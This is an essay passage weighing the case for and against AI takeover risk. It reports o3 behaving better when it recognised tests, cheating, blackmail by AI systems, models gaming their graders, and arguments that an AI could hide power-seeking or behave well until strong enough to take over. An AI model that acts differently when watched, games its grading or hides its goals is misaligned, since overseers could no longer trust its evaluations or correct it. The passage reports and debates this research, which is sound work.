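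In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, trained the o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model's reasoning also contained more remarks that it was probably in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

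Test results can be misleading when a model recognises some of the tests. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and 20 per cent of those it does not. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 20) = 4.8 per cent. If a newer version recognises 99 per cent, the measured rate falls to about 1.2 per cent. Both versions would still misbehave 20 per cent of the time in real work that they did not mistake for a test.

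Training against visible misbehaviour has a related problem. Seeking power often produces useful results that earn rewards, so *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising the visible cases could teach a system to hide its power-seeking. This is a reason to distrust good test results, but it does not show that a system is hiding anything. Researchers can check by monitoring real use, reading a model's reasoning and making tests harder to recognise.

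### Forecasts that fared badly

Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds, correctly, that a serial doom-monger can still be right, but a missed date is a good reason to give less weight to that person's next confident forecast.

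Omohundro's prediction about a chess robot has not held up well either. Chess programs far better than any human run on ordinary phones, and none of them resists being turned off. Omohundro could fairly reply that the argument concerned systems that model the world and improve themselves, whereas a chess program models only the board. But this would mean that skill at a task is not enough to produce the drives.

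In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values and dispositions. Developers instead trained models to imitate human writing, and the resulting systems could discuss ethics fluently before anyone had built a capable AI with such a simple goal. o3's cheating suggests that a model can imitate human values without having them. Still, the early writers did not expect the first widely capable systems to come from human text, and many of their examples depended on machines missing the obvious meaning of an instruction.

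### Whether anyone could prove the pessimists wrong

Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Their main target is Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI built with current methods would develop alien goals and eventually kill everyone. They accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they say that a theory about current training methods should make testable predictions about current systems, and that the book's theory explains results only after they are known. They also point out that millions of people use AI every day and hardly any of them catch it plotting against humanity.

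Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour shows little about a system's real motives, because developers trained it to seem friendly. They also argue that a weak AI can't take over, so it has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed, and that engineers will then have no second chance if they have got it wrong. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney's more cautious defence of instrumental convergence, supports part of this argument. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which no current system has.

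A danger may well give few early signs, and a claim that is hard to test can still be true. But years without such signs don't support the pessimists' theory, since optimists expect them too. Pessimists also have to treat evidence for and against their view consistently. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail, cheating and other bad behaviour by AI systems as support for their view. Suppose such behaviour had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if they were right and a 60 per cent chance if they were wrong. Seeing it would then multiply the odds in their favour by 1.5, and not seeing it would divide them by four, so they could not have dismissed its absence as uninformative.

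The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore strongest against the near-certainty in the book's title, and much weaker against someone who thinks catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance and wants precautions. The claim that superintelligent AI will be safe also cannot be tested before such a system exists.

Barnett and colleagues answer that there will be no sharp threshold. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. Systems of intermediate power would let people observe problems and fix them, as companies have done with each new version of their chatbots. This prediction could fail if systems gain power too quickly for people to respond, or if they hide their faults well enough that nobody knows what to fix.

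Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. The forecast sets a deadline, which most of the early arguments lacked, but it does not put a number on "high risk", and three years without a takeover would not refute it.

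Thorstad, writing five months earlier, thought that none of the leading arguments showed that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, and that governments needed a stronger case to justify their concern. Thorstad expects misplaced goals to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, whereas Christiano expects better systems to find better ways to satisfy the grader. Researchers could test these expectations against each other by measuring how often successive models cheat when they have no sign that anyone is checking.
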